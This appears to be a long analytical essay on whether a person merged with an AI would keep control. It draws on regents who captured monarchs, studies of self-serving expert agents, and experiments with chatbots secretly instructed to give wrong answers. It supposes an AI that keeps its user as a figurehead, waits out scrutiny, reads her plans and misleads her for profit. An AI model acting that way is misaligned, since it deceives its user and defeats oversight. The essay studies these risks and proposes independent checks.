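Designers could try to copy the brain's arrangement by training an AI from scratch on one person's signals of approval. She probably couldn't supply nearly enough of them to produce a capable system. Adjusting an already trained AI with her signals would be more practical, but her control would then depend on how completely they replaced what the AI had learned before.

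Even a perfect copy of the arrangement might disappoint her, because drives don't determine most of what a person does. A drive for status might lead one person to play chess and another to rob banks, depending on what each has learned. If the AI related to her cortex as her cortex relates to her drives, her wishes might determine little more than that she ended up content, and the AI would decide how. Musk's benign AI tries to please the limbic system, but people need the cortex to form many of the goals they care about most, such as finishing a novel or reforming the prisons. An AI could keep her drives satisfied while ignoring all of those goals.

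### Contraception, dieting and addiction

Natural selection favored sexual desire because it led to children. Contraception lets people satisfy the desire without having children, yet the drive still governs their behavior. Musk is therefore right that recreational sex shows the power of a drive. It also shows that a clever learner can trigger a signal while defeating the purpose of having it. An AI trained on its user's feelings of satisfaction could likewise produce those feelings while defeating their purpose.

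Byrnes doubts that even dieting is a rebellion by the cortex. He argues that a hunger striker's desires for food and freedom both ultimately come from innate drives, since a learner with no drives would have no reason to care about freedom. A dieter's wish to be thin might similarly come from a drive for social approval. But the drive that first produced a desire may no longer control it. In 1981, ten Irish republican prisoners starved themselves to death for a political cause that hunger couldn't make them give up, whatever drives first led them to care about it.

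The cortex can also determine which drive wins. Someone who keeps no cookies in the house uses foresight to help one drive beat another, and someone who takes a drug such as semaglutide weakens the appetite itself. An AI could have similar influence without any goals of its own, by being better at planning for some of a person's wishes than for others. If it was excellent at helping her get promoted but poor at helping her keep up her friendships, her life would probably drift toward work, even though she wanted both.

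Addiction reveals a weakness in this arrangement. Addictive drugs act on the brain's reward system without providing the food or company that normally activates it. The cortex learns, as usual, to pursue whatever brings the reward, sometimes with great ingenuity. The drives still steer the cortex, but the drug, and whoever supplies it, now has power over the drives. Food can exploit the same weakness less drastically. *AgRP neuron activity enhances reward-related consummatory behaviors during energy deficit in mice* suggests that the mechanisms that make rich food so attractive to hungry animals, once vital for survival, may now contribute to obesity.

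Musk himself expects AI to find this opening. In August 2025, according to Futurism, he predicted that AI would "one-shot the human limbic system", slang for overwhelming it in a single blow. He also predicted that AI would raise the birth rate, adding, "we're gonna program it that way". In that case the cortex would still follow a drive, but one directed by the people who programmed the AI.

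## The historical record of regents and ministers who ruled for monarchs

Royal ministers are a better test than the cortex of what happens when a capable agent works for a weaker principal, because a minister usually has ambitions of his own, while the cortex probably has no goals that compete with hunger or fear. Child rulers were very weak principals. The historian Emily Joan Ward writes in History Today's *Minor Monarchs* that between 500 and 1500, nearly 100 rulers in Europe and Byzantium came to the throne before the age of 15. Other people had to govern for them, and some of these regents did not give the power back.

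### The Frankish mayors of the palace

The Merovingian family ruled the Franks, in what is now France, Belgium and western Germany, from the fifth century until 751. A mayor of the palace ran the king's household, which let him decide who saw the king. Mayors gradually began to grant land and offices, and then to command the army. From 687 one family dominated the post.

The best-known description of the result comes from Einhard, a scholar at Charlemagne's court. He writes that the last Merovingian king sat on his throne with long hair and a beard and received ambassadors, but gave them answers that others had suggested or even dictated. The king lived on one small estate and an allowance that the mayor could stop. If Einhard is right, the king's goals governed nothing, because the ambassadors would have heard the mayor's answer even if the king had wanted to give a different one.

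The mayors kept such kings because the Franks expected a Merovingian on the throne. In the 650s a mayor named Grimoald sent the young heir to Ireland and made his own son king, and rival Franks captured and executed Grimoald. Charles Martel, a much stronger mayor, left the throne empty when a king died in 737 and was able to rule without one until his own death four years later. His sons Pippin and Carloman then faced revolts. According to *The Cambridge Medieval History Book IX*, they learned from a year of turbulence that they needed a royal title behind their power, so they found an obscure Merovingian, Childeric III, and made him king.

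Pippin replaced Childeric in 751. Frankish annals report that he first asked Pope Zachary whether a man with no power should be called king, and that Zachary said the title should go to whoever held the power. With the Church's support, Pippin no longer needed a Merovingian king, and he sent Childeric to a monastery.

Einhard's account deserves some suspicion, since Charlemagne was Pippin's son. Brittain (2025) points out that sixth- and seventh-century accounts are full of energetic, murderous kings, while Einhard describes feeble ones. Palmer (2025), in *'Do-Nothing Kings'*, suggests that the dynasty got its reputation for idleness partly because it cared more about administration than war. In the 16th century, the lawyer François Hotman suspected that Pippin's family had found clever writers to exaggerate the old kings' idleness, and *The Illusion of Royal Power in the Carolingian Annals*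 counts Einhard among them. The mayors won in the end, but the kings may have kept some influence for much longer than Einhard admits.

### The Fujiwara regents

The Fujiwara family dominated Japan's government for much of the ninth to eleventh centuries without a large army, mainly through marriage. Fujiwara daughters married emperors, and their sons often grew up in the mother's family home. When one of these boys became emperor, his Fujiwara grandfather or uncle served as regent. Fujiwara no Yoshifusa set the pattern in 858, when he began governing for his eight-year-old grandson. Emperors often abdicated young, which allowed another child to take the throne. In 1016 Fujiwara no Michinaga pressed the ailing Emperor Sanjō to step down in favor of Michinaga's seven-year-old grandson.

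The regents also controlled many appointments and drew income from private estates. They could also put pressure on an emperor by refusing to work. In 887 Emperor Uda issued a decree to Yoshifusa's heir, Mototsune, who took its wording as an insult. Mototsune stopped handling government business until Uda withdrew the decree the following year.

A Fujiwara had little to gain from becoming emperor himself. The imperial line claimed descent from the sun goddess, and a usurper would have undermined the belief that made his grandson worth controlling. But the arrangement depended on Fujiwara daughters bearing emperors' sons. Michinaga's son also married his daughters to emperors, but none of them had a son who survived. In 1068 Go-Sanjō became the first emperor in about 170 years whose mother was not a Fujiwara, and he began checking the legal titles of private estates. His son abdicated and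 then governed from retirement for decades, so control of young emperors passed from their maternal grandfathers to their fathers. The Fujiwara continued to supply regents until the 19th century, though mostly without their earlier power.

### Cao Cao and the last Han emperor

By the year 196, rival warlords had divided the armies of China's Han dynasty among themselves. One of them, Cao Cao, took the homeless 15-year-old Emperor Xian to his base. A stronger warlord, Yuan Shao, had passed up the chance. According to the Chinese histories, some of Yuan's advisers warned that he would have to ask permission for everything if the emperor was nearby. Cao Cao got that permission easily, and he could appoint officials by imperial decree and call his enemies rebels. His soldiers guarded the palace, and state farms fed his army.

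Xian could still reach a few people. In 200 Cao Cao executed several courtiers who said the emperor had secretly ordered them to kill Cao Cao. In 214 he had Empress Fu killed over an old letter that asked her father to act against him, and one of Cao Cao's daughters took her place. Cao Cao never claimed the throne. Wang Mang, an earlier regent, had done so in AD 9, and rebels had killed him 14 years later. Cao Cao's son made Xian abdicate in 220 and founded a new dynasty, but it soon lost power in much the same way. A general named Sima Yi seized control of its government in 249, and his grandson became emperor in 266.

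### The Rana prime ministers of Nepal

Jung Bahadur, an army officer, became prime minister of Nepal in 1846 after he, his brothers and their soldiers killed dozens of leading nobles at the palace. The next year he replaced the king with the king's son. His family, which took the name Rana, kept the premiership for more than a century. The Ranas held the senior army commands, treated surplus revenue as their own, married into the royal family and largely confined the kings to the palace. They left the dynasty in place because many Nepalis regarded the king as an incarnation of the god Vishnu, and because their own right to office came from a royal decree.

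The premiership passed from brother to brother before going to the next generation, so ambitious relatives had reason to be impatient. Nephews murdered one prime minister in 1885, and another lost the job to his brother in 1901 after less than four months. These feuds changed which Rana ruled, but the king stayed under the family's control.

In November 1950 King Tribhuvan left the palace with his family, supposedly for a hunting trip, and drove to the Indian embassy. The Ranas still controlled the army and the treasury, but they had lost control of the king in whose name they governed. They put his three-year-old grandson on the throne, but India refused to recognize the boy and an armed revolt broke out. Tribhuvan returned in February 1951, and the Ranas' sole rule ended.

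### Ministers who fell or stayed subordinate

Roger Mortimer and his lover, Queen Isabella, overthrew her husband Edward II of England and governed from 1327 in the name of her 14-year-old son, Edward III. Mortimer surrounded the boy with his own people. In 1330 Edward secretly let the pope know that only letters with the words *Pater Sancte* in his own handwriting expressed his real wishes. That October, when Edward was not quite 18, about two dozen of his friends entered Nottingham Castle through an underground passage and seized Mortimer. Edward had him executed the same year, as Unofficial Royalty's *Protectors and Regents of England* recounts.

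Cardinal Richelieu, chief minister of France from 1624 to 1642, was a far abler politician than Mortimer, and his king, Louis XIII, was an adult. Richelieu placed his allies in office, grew very rich, and often put decisions to Louis in memoranda that argued for one option. But in November 1630 the king's mother demanded that Louis dismiss Richelieu, and for a day the court believed he would. Louis was free to dismiss Richelieu but chose to keep him, and she ended up in exile. It is harder to tell whose goals governed French policy, because the two men agreed on so much of it.

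Otto von Bismarck had run Prussia, and then Germany, for almost 28 years when Wilhelm II forced him out in March 1890. Few historians would call Wilhelm the abler man. In one of their last quarrels, Wilhelm wanted to repeal an 1852 order that required Prussian ministers to go through Bismarck, the minister-president, instead of dealing with the king directly. Bismarck refused, and Wilhelm demanded his resignation. Bismarck had often threatened to resign under Wilhelm's grandfather, who thought he couldn't manage without him. The threat was useless against Wilhelm, who wanted him gone, since the constitution let the emperor dismiss the chancellor and the army was loyal to the crown.

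Other regents gave up power more quietly. Philippe d'Orléans governed France for the young Louis XV from 1715 and would have been next in line if the boy had died. He handed over power in 1723, when Louis came of age. In England, William Marshal became guardian of the nine-year-old Henry III in 1216 and passed him into the care of the pope's representative before dying in 1219. Marshal's government had agreed in 1218 to make no permanent grants under the royal seal until Henry came of age, which would have made it hard for even a bad regent to give away crown property permanently.

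Giving up power could be dangerous. Peter of Portugal, regent for his nephew Alfonso V, gave up the office in 1448 and died fighting the king's army the next year. A regent who expected a similar fate would have a strong reason to keep power.

| Minister or family | Who controlled access to the monarch | Who commanded enough soldiers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frankish mayors | Mayor | Mayor | Mayor became king in 751 |
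| Fujiwara | Mother's family | Neither side had a large army | Emperors regained ground after 1068 |
| Cao family | Cao | Cao | Cao Cao's son took the throne in 220 |
| Ranas | Ranas | Ranas | Fell after the king escaped |
| Mortimer | Mortimer, with gaps | Mortimer, but not inside the castle that night | Executed in 1330 |
| Richelieu | Shared with family and favorites | King | Served until his death in 1642 |
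| Bismarck | Disputed | King | Dismissed in 1890 |

The captured monarchs faced ministers who held several control points at once and had removed anyone else who could have helped them. Jung Bahadur killed most of the nobles who might have sided with the king, whereas Mortimer left England full of resentful barons. Louis XIII and Wilhelm II could replace a minister just by deciding to. The gap in ability mattered most at the beginning, when a child couldn't govern and an adult got the chance to take the control points. Whoever held them when the child grew up tended to stay in charge. These cases are too few, and too deliberately chosen, to show how often that happened.

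### Why rulers might choose less able ministers

A ruler can also avoid the problem by hiring someone less capable. In *Dictators and Their Viziers*, the economists Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin model a ruler whose enemies try to win over his vizier, or chief minister. The vizier wants to join a plot only if it will succeed. An able vizier is better at judging which threats are serious, which makes him more useful to the ruler but also better at knowing when to betray him.

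Some invented numbers show how this works. Suppose loyalty is worth 1 to the vizier, joining a successful plot is worth 2, and joining a failed one is worth 0 because the ruler executes him. Three plots in ten are strong enough to succeed if he joins. A vizier who can't tell strong plots from weak ones expects 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 from joining, so he always stays loyal. One who can tell perfectly joins every strong plot, and the ruler falls 30 percent of the time. If the vizier judges each kind of plot correctly with probability $q$, he joins the ones that look strong when

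$$2 \times \frac{0.3q}{0.3q+0.7(1-q)} > 1, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad q > 0.7$$

A ruler in this position can safely hire a vizier who is right 69 percent of the time, but one who is right 71 percent of the time would topple him in about a fifth of all plots.

The ruler could offer more for loyalty, but he can pay only if he survives. A vizier who knows a plot is strong will stay loyal only for an expected reward of at least 2. If the plot has an even chance of succeeding without the vizier, he will collect only half the time, so the ruler must promise at least 4. Weak rulers therefore have the most reason to choose mediocre ministers.

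In *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (The Moscow Times, 2013), one of the model's authors calls it a "toy model" that is no good for precise forecasts. Other mechanisms can produce the same trade-off between loyalty and competence. In Zakharov's *The Loyalty-Competence Trade-Off in Dictatorships and Outside Options for Subordinates* (2016), incompetent subordinates work harder to protect the current ruler because they can expect less than competent ones under a new ruler. In a later model by Egorov and Sonin, repression makes losing power more dangerous for the ruler, who then cares even more about loyalty and makes worse decisions. Gehlbach and two colleagues are working on a theory in which the agent can try to become the principal through a coup, a possibility that the usual economic models of advice and delegation leave out.

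If rulers did avoid very able ministers, the historical record understates what such ministers could have done. People choosing an AI might be less cautious. A sultan could accept a less able vizier as long as neighboring rulers did the same, but someone who chose a weaker AI for safety might lose her job to someone who chose a stronger one.

### How much the monarch's own ability mattered

In *History's Masters*, Ottinger and Voigtländer (2025) estimated how much the ability of European monarchs affected their states, using 339 reigns in 13 states between the 10th and 18th centuries. The ratings of ability come from Frederick Adams Woods, an American biologist who graded rulers in 1913 from historians' accounts. Those historians may have called a king clever because his kingdom did well, so the economists used inbreeding to separate the effect of a king's ability from this bias. Royal families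 had married their relatives for centuries without knowing that it harmed their children, so a king's degree of inbreeding affected his ability but was settled before he was born.

Ottinger and Voigtländer estimate that an increase of one standard deviation in a ruler's ability enlarged the state's territory by about 16 percent over a reign and its urban population by about 14 percent. If able ministers had routinely made up for weak kings, a king's ability should have mattered much less. Carlos II of Spain, who was more inbred than a typical child of a brother and sister, could neither choose his own ministers nor keep them in power, according to a historian whom Ottinger and Voigtländer cite. Carlos III, who came to the throne 59 years after Carlos II died, picked capable ministers, and Spain flourished.

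These two examples also suggest that rulers may have mattered largely because good ones picked good ministers. The main analysis doesn't measure ministers' ability, so it can't separate a king's own decisions from those of the people he appointed. A state's growth also doesn't show whose goals governed it, because most kings and ministers wanted more land.

Parliaments seem to have made up for weak rulers better than ministers did. Where a ruler faced substantial limits on his authority, his ability made no detectable difference to territory or cities. That finding rests on few cases, because only about 5 percent of the reigns were constrained in this way. The ability ratings are also rough. A research assistant who regraded 171 of the rulers matched Woods's grade for 98 and gave the opposite grade for 20.

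Regents governed in 65 of the reigns, about a fifth. The *Supplement to History's Masters* explains that when someone outside the royal family held a regency, Woods treated the monarch as absent or weak. A minister who governed very well for a child therefore counted as evidence that monarchs were unimportant. The data cover how the country did under him but not whether he later gave the power back, which limits their use for studying capture.

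### What counts as losing the throne

Stuart Armstrong's list of child monarchs whom guardians or ministers overthrew does not show whether adult monarchs fared any better. *Delivering Stability* (Kokkonen and Sundell, 2014) comes closest to answering this, with data on 961 monarchs in 42 European states between 1000 and 1800. Monarchs who came to power young were, if anything, slightly safer. In one version of the analysis, each additional year of age at accession raised the risk of deposition by about 2 percent, so someone crowned at 30 faced a risk about 50 percent higher than someone crowned at 10. In another version, age made no clear difference.

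The rules of succession mattered more. Domestic rivals deposed 16 percent of monarchs where the eldest son inherited, 49 percent where elites elected the king, and 57 percent where the crown went to the king's brothers first. Kokkonen and Sundell argue that a son can wait for the king to die, while a brother of about the king's age may die first. Monarchs succeeded by brothers were four to six times as likely to lose the throne by force as those succeeded by sons. Part of this link may be reverse causation, since someone who overthrows a king has little reason to let the king's son inherit. But the pattern fits the Ranas, who used a similar rule for the premiership and kept overthrowing one another.

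The study has a serious limitation for the question of who governs. Kokkonen and Sundell measure how often monarchs lost formal authority, and they count regents only as servants of the monarch. A king who reigned for 40 years and never made a decision would appear in their data as a success. Their measure would also miss cases like the Fujiwara and the Ranas, who took real authority while leaving the monarch in place.

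Written history has a similar bias. Chroniclers reliably recorded ministers who seized the crown, which makes usurpation look more common than it was. A minister who quietly controlled a king left documents in the king's name, which later readers may mistake for the king's own decisions. The first error makes ministers look more dangerous than they were and the second makes them look less so, but nobody knows which error is larger.

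### How an AI would differ from a minister

Kings and ministers were both human and differed little in raw ability. The largest gaps were between child kings and the adults who ruled for them, and those closed as the children grew up. Edward III outwitted Mortimer less than four years after becoming king. A person whose AI kept improving would instead fall further behind every year.

Ministers also had rivals, grew old and needed successors. The Fujiwara lost power because their daughters had no sons, and the Ranas wasted much of their energy on family feuds. An AI wouldn't need an heir, and it could wait. A minister of 50 who wanted the throne had perhaps 20 years to act, so a decade of good behavior was some evidence about his intentions. The same decade would be much weaker evidence about an AI that expected to run for centuries.

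The monarchs who recovered their power did so with plans that their ministers didn't discover. Edward had friends outside Mortimer's control and a way to mark his own letters, and Tribhuvan used a hunting trip as an excuse. An implant that could read intentions might detect such a plan before the person had finished forming it. Before she had any reason to suspect the AI, she would need to have other people she could turn to and to have agreed with them on how to identify messages that were really hers.

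The comparison holds best for legitimacy. In a merged system, the law recognizes the human as the one who signs contracts, owns the bank account and votes. An AI with goals of its own would therefore want to keep her and have her appear in charge, for much the same reason that the mayors kept a Merovingian king. That reason would weaken if courts began to accept an AI's own signature, just as Pippin no longer needed Childeric once he had the pope's approval.

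## Field studies of clients and their better-informed agents

People hire doctors, mechanics and financial advisers who know far more than they do. In these markets, economists can measure how often agents serve their clients honestly and how much the dishonest ones take, whereas chronicles record only the ministers who seized a throne. Such services are *credence goods*, meaning that the client often can't tell even afterward whether she got what she needed. To study them, a researcher needs an independent way to know what the client needed.

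### What agents take

Real estate agents sometimes sell their own homes, which shows what they do when they keep the whole sale price. Levitt and Syverson (2008), in *Market Distortions When Agents Are Better Informed*, compared about 3,300 such sales near Chicago with about 95,000 sales of clients' homes. The agents' own homes sold for 3.7 percent more than similar houses and stayed on the market 9.5 days longer.

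The likely reason is that a seller's agent typically keeps only about 1.5 percent of the sale price after splitting the commission with others. If waiting would add $11,100 to the price of a $300,000 house, the agent would get about $170 of that and the client more than $10,000. An agent who thinks $170 isn't worth the extra work will urge the client to take an early offer.

Agents may also own nicer homes in ways the data don't capture, or be more patient sellers. But the gap was wider on blocks where the houses differed more, so clients had less to compare theirs with. *Asymmetric Information and Personal Affiliations in Brokered Housing Transactions* (Lopez, 2019) adds that agents seem to use their knowledge to time the market, and that informative public property records reduce their advantage.

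Taxi drivers in Athens adjusted to what their passengers seemed to know. In *Don't get taken for a ride* (Balafoutas, 2013), five undercover researchers took 348 rides, traveling the same routes in groups of three. One passenger named the destination in Greek, another added in Greek that he didn't know the city, and the third said the same in English. Drivers took detours about twice as long with the two who said they didn't know the city as with the first passenger. They also overcharged about one in five English speakers and about one in twenty Greek speakers, who presumably knew the national fare rules.

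Most taxi drivers were honest, although they had a financial incentive to cheat. An earlier version of the study, *What Drives Taxi Drivers?* (2011), calculates that a minute of detour earned a driver €0.37 and a minute in a traffic jam only €0.16, and drivers kept the whole fare. Across its 174 rides, the average detour was one kilometer in a ride of about 13. That version also found that drivers cheated richer-looking passengers more, but the effect disappeared in the published version, Balafoutas, Beck and colleagues' *What Drives Taxi Drivers?* (2013). A later experiment, *Second-Degree Moral Hazard in a Real-World Credence Goods Market*, found that drivers were about 13 percent more likely to overcharge passengers who mentioned that their employer was paying, and who therefore had less reason to check the bill.

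Garages did worse in a test by the economist Henry Schneider, which *Should you trust your auto repair garage?* (2012) summarizes. Schneider loosened the battery cable of a used Subaru, drained some coolant and took the car to 40 garages. He told each one that it sometimes didn't start and asked for a thorough inspection. Only 27 told him about the cable, and 11 mentioned the coolant, although a lack of it can ruin an engine. Ten recommended expensive repairs that the car plainly didn't need. Schneider couldn't rule out incompetence, and overlooking the coolant looks more like carelessness than greed, since a garage could have charged for fixing it. Dentists have faced a similar test, and Schwarz gives their rate of unnecessary treatment as 28 percent in *Credence Goods*.

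For *The Market for Financial Advice* (2012), Mullainathan, Noeth and Schoar sent trained auditors with different investment portfolios to financial advisers. When an auditor's portfolio reflected a mistake that tends to earn advisers money, such as chasing funds that had recently done well, the advisers often encouraged the mistake. They also pushed higher-fee funds on auditors who already had a well-diversified, low-fee portfolio. *Redefining Suitable Financial Advice* (2018), by ideas42, estimates that such conflicts of interest cost investors in the United States $17 billion a year and lower their returns by about one percentage point. Savings that grow at 5 percent a year instead of 6 end up about a quarter smaller after 30 years.

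In childbirth, the agent's income can affect whether the client has surgery. Obstetricians usually earn more from a cesarean than from a vaginal birth. Gruber and Owings (1996) reasoned that as US fertility fell between 1970 and 1982, obstetricians would perform more cesareans to protect their incomes. They found that a 10 percent fall in a state's fertility was associated with a rise of about 0.6 percentage points in its cesarean rate. Fertility fell about 13.5 percent over the period, so this effect would account for only about 0.8 points of a national rise of more than ten points.

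Gruber and two colleagues later found a larger effect. Their paper, *Physician fees and procedure intensity*, attributes half to three-quarters of the difference in cesarean rates between Medicaid and privately insured patients to differences in fees. *Physician Financial Incentives and Cesarean Delivery* repeated the analysis with the same data and found that much of this effect came from coincidental trends. The remaining effect was about one extra cesarean per hundred births for each additional $1,000 in the fee. Money evidently affects some of these decisions, but doctors don't perform a cesarean every time it would earn them more.

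### From overcharging to capture

A driver who takes a detour still goes to the passenger's hotel. *Capture* goes further, because the agent comes to shape the principal's decisions or the oversight meant to restrain the agent.

Financial advisers can capture their clients' decisions without being greedy. Foerster and colleagues (2017) studied Canadian investors and found that age, income, stated tolerance for risk and other client characteristics explained only about 12 percent of the variation in how much risk clients took. Adding the adviser's identity raised this to about 30 percent. Some clients may have picked advisers who thought as they did, which would make the advisers' influence look larger than it was. Still, many people seem to hold the portfolio their adviser likes. Three of the same researchers later found that advisers made mistakes with their own money similar to those their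 clients made, trading too much and buying expensive funds. An AI that sincerely wanted the best for its user could also govern her investments through its opinions.

Control over options also matters in real estate. In the United States, the seller has traditionally offered a commission to the buyer's agent. Barwick, Pathak and Wong (2017) examined more than 600,000 listings in Massachusetts and found that homes whose sellers offered buyers' agents a low commission were 5 percent less likely to sell and took 12 percent longer to do so, apparently because agents steered buyers away from them.

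Directors set a chief executive's pay on behalf of shareholders and can fire her. In *Pay without Performance* (2004), the law professors Lucian Bebchuk and Jesse Fried argue that executives have largely taken control of this process, because directors want to keep their seats and executives influence who gets nominated. They think public outrage is one of the main limits on executive pay, which gives companies a reason to hide pay in generous pensions and other forms that outsiders overlook.

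Bertrand and Mullainathan (2001) tested this idea by looking at whether executives are paid for luck. Oil executives don't set the world price of oil, but their pay rose when the price did, about as much as it rose when their companies gained value in general. In a broader set of companies, each additional large shareholder on the board reduced pay for luck by 23 to 33 percent. Davis and Hausman (2020) still found pay for luck at US oil and gas companies, where a 10 percent rise in oil prices went with a 2 percent rise in executive pay, and pay rose more in good times than it fell in bad ones.

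On the rival view, markets set executive pay. Gabaix and Landier (2008) point out that the pay of US chief executives and the value of large companies both rose about sixfold between 1980 and 2003. In their model, replacing the 250th most able chief executive with the best one would raise a company's value by only 0.016 percent, which is still a lot of money at a very large company. The model fits earlier decades less well, because companies grew then while pay barely moved. Both views may be partly right, with markets explaining the general level of pay better than they explain rewards for luck.

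For merging with AI, a finding about dismissal matters more than the dispute over pay. Coles, Daniel and Naveen (2014) measured the share of a company's directors who had joined the board after the chief executive took office. Where that share was higher, the chief executive earned more and the board was less likely to fire her for poor performance, even though it still had the formal authority to do so. Similarly, a person's judgments about her AI might increasingly be ones she had formed with its help.

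Regulators are supposed to control companies on the public's behalf. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries generally acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. In one of his examples, US states in the 1930s tended to set stricter weight limits on trucks where trucks threatened the railroads more. Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018) found that US patent examiners granted more patents to companies that later hired them, and that these patents were of lower quality.

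The prospect of a job in industry doesn't always make regulators lenient. A 2015 study of lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices US financial markets, found that those who went on to private law firms had generally been tougher in enforcement, perhaps to show their skill. A regulator can also lose control just by relying on the company's knowledge. US regulators let Boeing employees do much of the safety certification of the 737 MAX. Boeing got permission to leave a new flight-control system out of the pilots' manual, and 346 people died in two crashes in which that system repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down.

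### What reduced the losses

Clients who know a little about a problem can end up paying more to have it fixed. Kerschbamer, Neururer and Sutter (2023), in *Credence goods markets, online information and repair prices*, loosened the memory modules in identical laptops and sent them to 119 German repair shops. Fixing the laptops only required pushing the modules back in. Some customers mentioned a cause they had found online, and others gave a price limit that fitted one of the possible causes.

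| What the customer told the shop | Average price |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the cause or price | €38 |
| Correct guess (memory) | €45 |
| Limit of €50 | €47 |
| Wrong guess (main board) | €67 |
| Limit of €200 | €87 |

The average for the wrong guess leaves out one bill of €450. The differences among the first three prices could easily be chance, but the two highest prices stand out. When the researchers later surveyed 30 shops, 26 said a wrong guess would probably or certainly not add to the work. Shops claimed unnecessary services in 22 percent of the cases with a wrong guess or high limit, compared with 7 percent of the other cases. They seem to have charged more when the customer expected a bigger problem. Even with the €50 limit, about a third of the shops charged more than that.

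Clients with real expertise fare better. US hospitals with a financial incentive to perform cesareans performed more of them on mothers in general, but not on mothers who were physicians. The physicians and their babies also had fewer complications. A Swiss study found that ordinary people were a third more likely to have one of seven major operations than doctors and their families. But *Credence Goods and Fraudulent Experts* (2001) notes that lawyers and their families had surgery about as rarely as doctors' families. Lawyers usually know little medicine but know how to sue, so an agent's fear of consequences may protect a client as well as the client's own knowledge does.

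How informed a client seems can also affect the price they are quoted. The Columbian's *Women more likely to be ripped off on auto repairs* (2013) describes an experiment in which men and women called repair shops about a new radiator. Shops quoted men the same price whether or not they seemed to know the going rate, but quoted women more if they seemed not to know it.

Clients have had little success in restraining experts by mentioning a second opinion. Kerschbamer and colleagues describe one experiment in which a customer told computer repair shops that another expert had already looked at the machine, and another in which a patient told dentists that he was waiting for an opinion online. Neither tactic significantly reduced prices or overtreatment. A shop may guess that a customer who has already paid for one diagnosis won't pay for a third. A client could still benefit from comparing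 the opinions and taking the better one, which these experiments did not test.

Reputation has helped in some markets. Kerschbamer and colleagues sent laptops to 58 shops in Berlin and paid an average of €43 at those with better online ratings and €60 at those with worse ones. Reviewers mostly wrote about friendliness and whether the repair worked, but these seem to go along with honest pricing. Among reviews that Yelp considered unreliable, better ratings went with higher prices. But in Schneider's experiment, garages treated an apparent repeat customer about the same as someone passing through.

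The desire for a good reputation can also encourage the wrong behavior. *How Do Consumers Motivate Experts?* found that California drivers were 30 percent more likely to return to an emissions inspector who had passed their car than one who had failed it. Inspectors who wanted repeat business therefore had reason to be lenient, even though leniency defeated the purpose of the inspection.

Disclosure has backfired in experiments. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) had people estimate the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen it up close. Advisers who earned more when the estimates were high suggested about $20 when their conflict of interest was secret and about $24 when it was disclosed. Listeners discounted the advice, but not by enough. Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, also report that disclosure can make the problem worse, and suggest that it may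 be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients. But competition isn't always enough. In the German laptop experiment, the number of rival shops within five kilometers had no detectable effect on the price.

One remedy is to stop the audited party from choosing and paying its own auditor. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit. Duflo and colleagues (2013) ran an experiment with 473 factories. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund, had other people repeat some of the measurements, and later rewarded accuracy. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to falsely report that a factory met the standard, and the factories reduced their pollution.

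### Limits on agents or on their opportunities

The typical agent in these studies takes a few percent of a house price or adds a kilometer to a ride, without gaining broader control over the client's life. Even the pay of the top five executives at US public companies equaled only about a tenth of company profits in the early 2000s, and not all of that pay was rent. Bad decisions by a captured board could cost shareholders far more, but those losses would be harder to measure.

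One explanation is that most people have scruples. Four out of five foreigners in Athens paid the correct fare, although they probably wouldn't have noticed a wrong one. But institutions clearly matter too. In Gujarat, random assignment ensured that the honest auditors were no more scrupulous at the start than the others. They became more truthful because they no longer depended on the factories and someone might check their work.

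Some agents do take over when the client can't dismiss them or check on them. Nevada courts appointed April Parks as guardian to many elderly people, some of whom didn't know until she arrived to move them out of their homes. She controlled their money, their medical care and often their contact with relatives. In 2019 a judge sentenced her to at least 16 years in prison for exploitation, theft and related crimes. One case can't show how common such abuse is, but Parks didn't need to be unusually clever, because she had legal control over clients whom few people listened to.

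The measured losses may also understate the losses agents cause in general, because researchers can measure fraud only when they know what honest service would have been. Schneider knew what was wrong with his car because he had created the faults himself. Advice about whom to marry or what to work on for the next ten years is harder to check, and an AI built into someone's thinking might give her such advice every day.

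Several of the usual protections would be weaker against an AI implant that could read its user's thoughts. A taxi passenger can pretend to know the way, and Balafoutas suggests that patients invent a doctor in the family, but the implant would know exactly what its user couldn't check. Her ratings of the implant would be unreliable if it could affect her mood. She could still ask another adviser, provided the implant didn't rephrase her question or influence how she interpreted the answer. She could also separate diagnosis from treatment, as *Credence Goods and Fraudulent Experts* recommends for repairs, by refusing any implant whose maker earned money from the purchases it suggested.

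The protections that depend least on the judgment of the person with the implant look the most promising. Companies that make implants could pay into a common fund for inspectors they didn't choose, as in Gujarat. The inspectors could also plant faults. In the early 1990s, California investigators took cars that had only simple brake problems to Sears auto centers, which recommended unnecessary repairs about 90 percent of the time. Sears then stopped paying its service advisers by commission. An inspector could give a person's AI a chance to mislead her profitably on a question whose answer the inspector knew. She couldn't know about the test, because the AI might learn of it from her. Kerschbamer and colleagues likewise didn't tell the people who carried their laptops into the shops what the experiment was about.

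## Experiments on people who decide with AI advice

Schneider planted faults in a car to see which garages would tell him about them. Researchers can similarly make an AI give wrong answers or pursue a hidden aim, then see whether the people it advises notice. If they also randomly assign people to different versions of the AI, the experiment comes close to the intervention test for governing goals.

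### Deferring on facts and adopting goals

A woman who wants a quiet vacation asks her AI which hotel is quiet and books the one it names. She has deferred to the AI on a fact. If the AI was wrong, she still wants quiet and will look for another hotel when she hears the nightclub next door. But if she has come to like nightclubs after a year of talking to the AI, she has adopted a new goal, and correcting her about noise levels would not change her booking. An experimenter can tell the two cases apart by giving people the true facts afterward and seeing whether they return to their old choice.

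Deferring to an AI on facts can be enough to let its goals govern a person's decision. Honest mistakes don't serve any goal, but an AI that wanted a commission, like the booking agent in the earlier example, could falsely tell its user that the hotel paying the commission was quiet.

Many experiments measure opinions, which are harder to classify. People who decide that social media is bad for society may have learned something about its effects, or they may have come to care more about effects they already knew about.

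### Following wrong answers

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave people reasoning problems with a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known problem of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. In the first experiment, 359 people answered seven such problems in a laboratory, and two-thirds of them could consult a chatbot. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some problems and the tempting wrong answer to others, always with a confident explanation.

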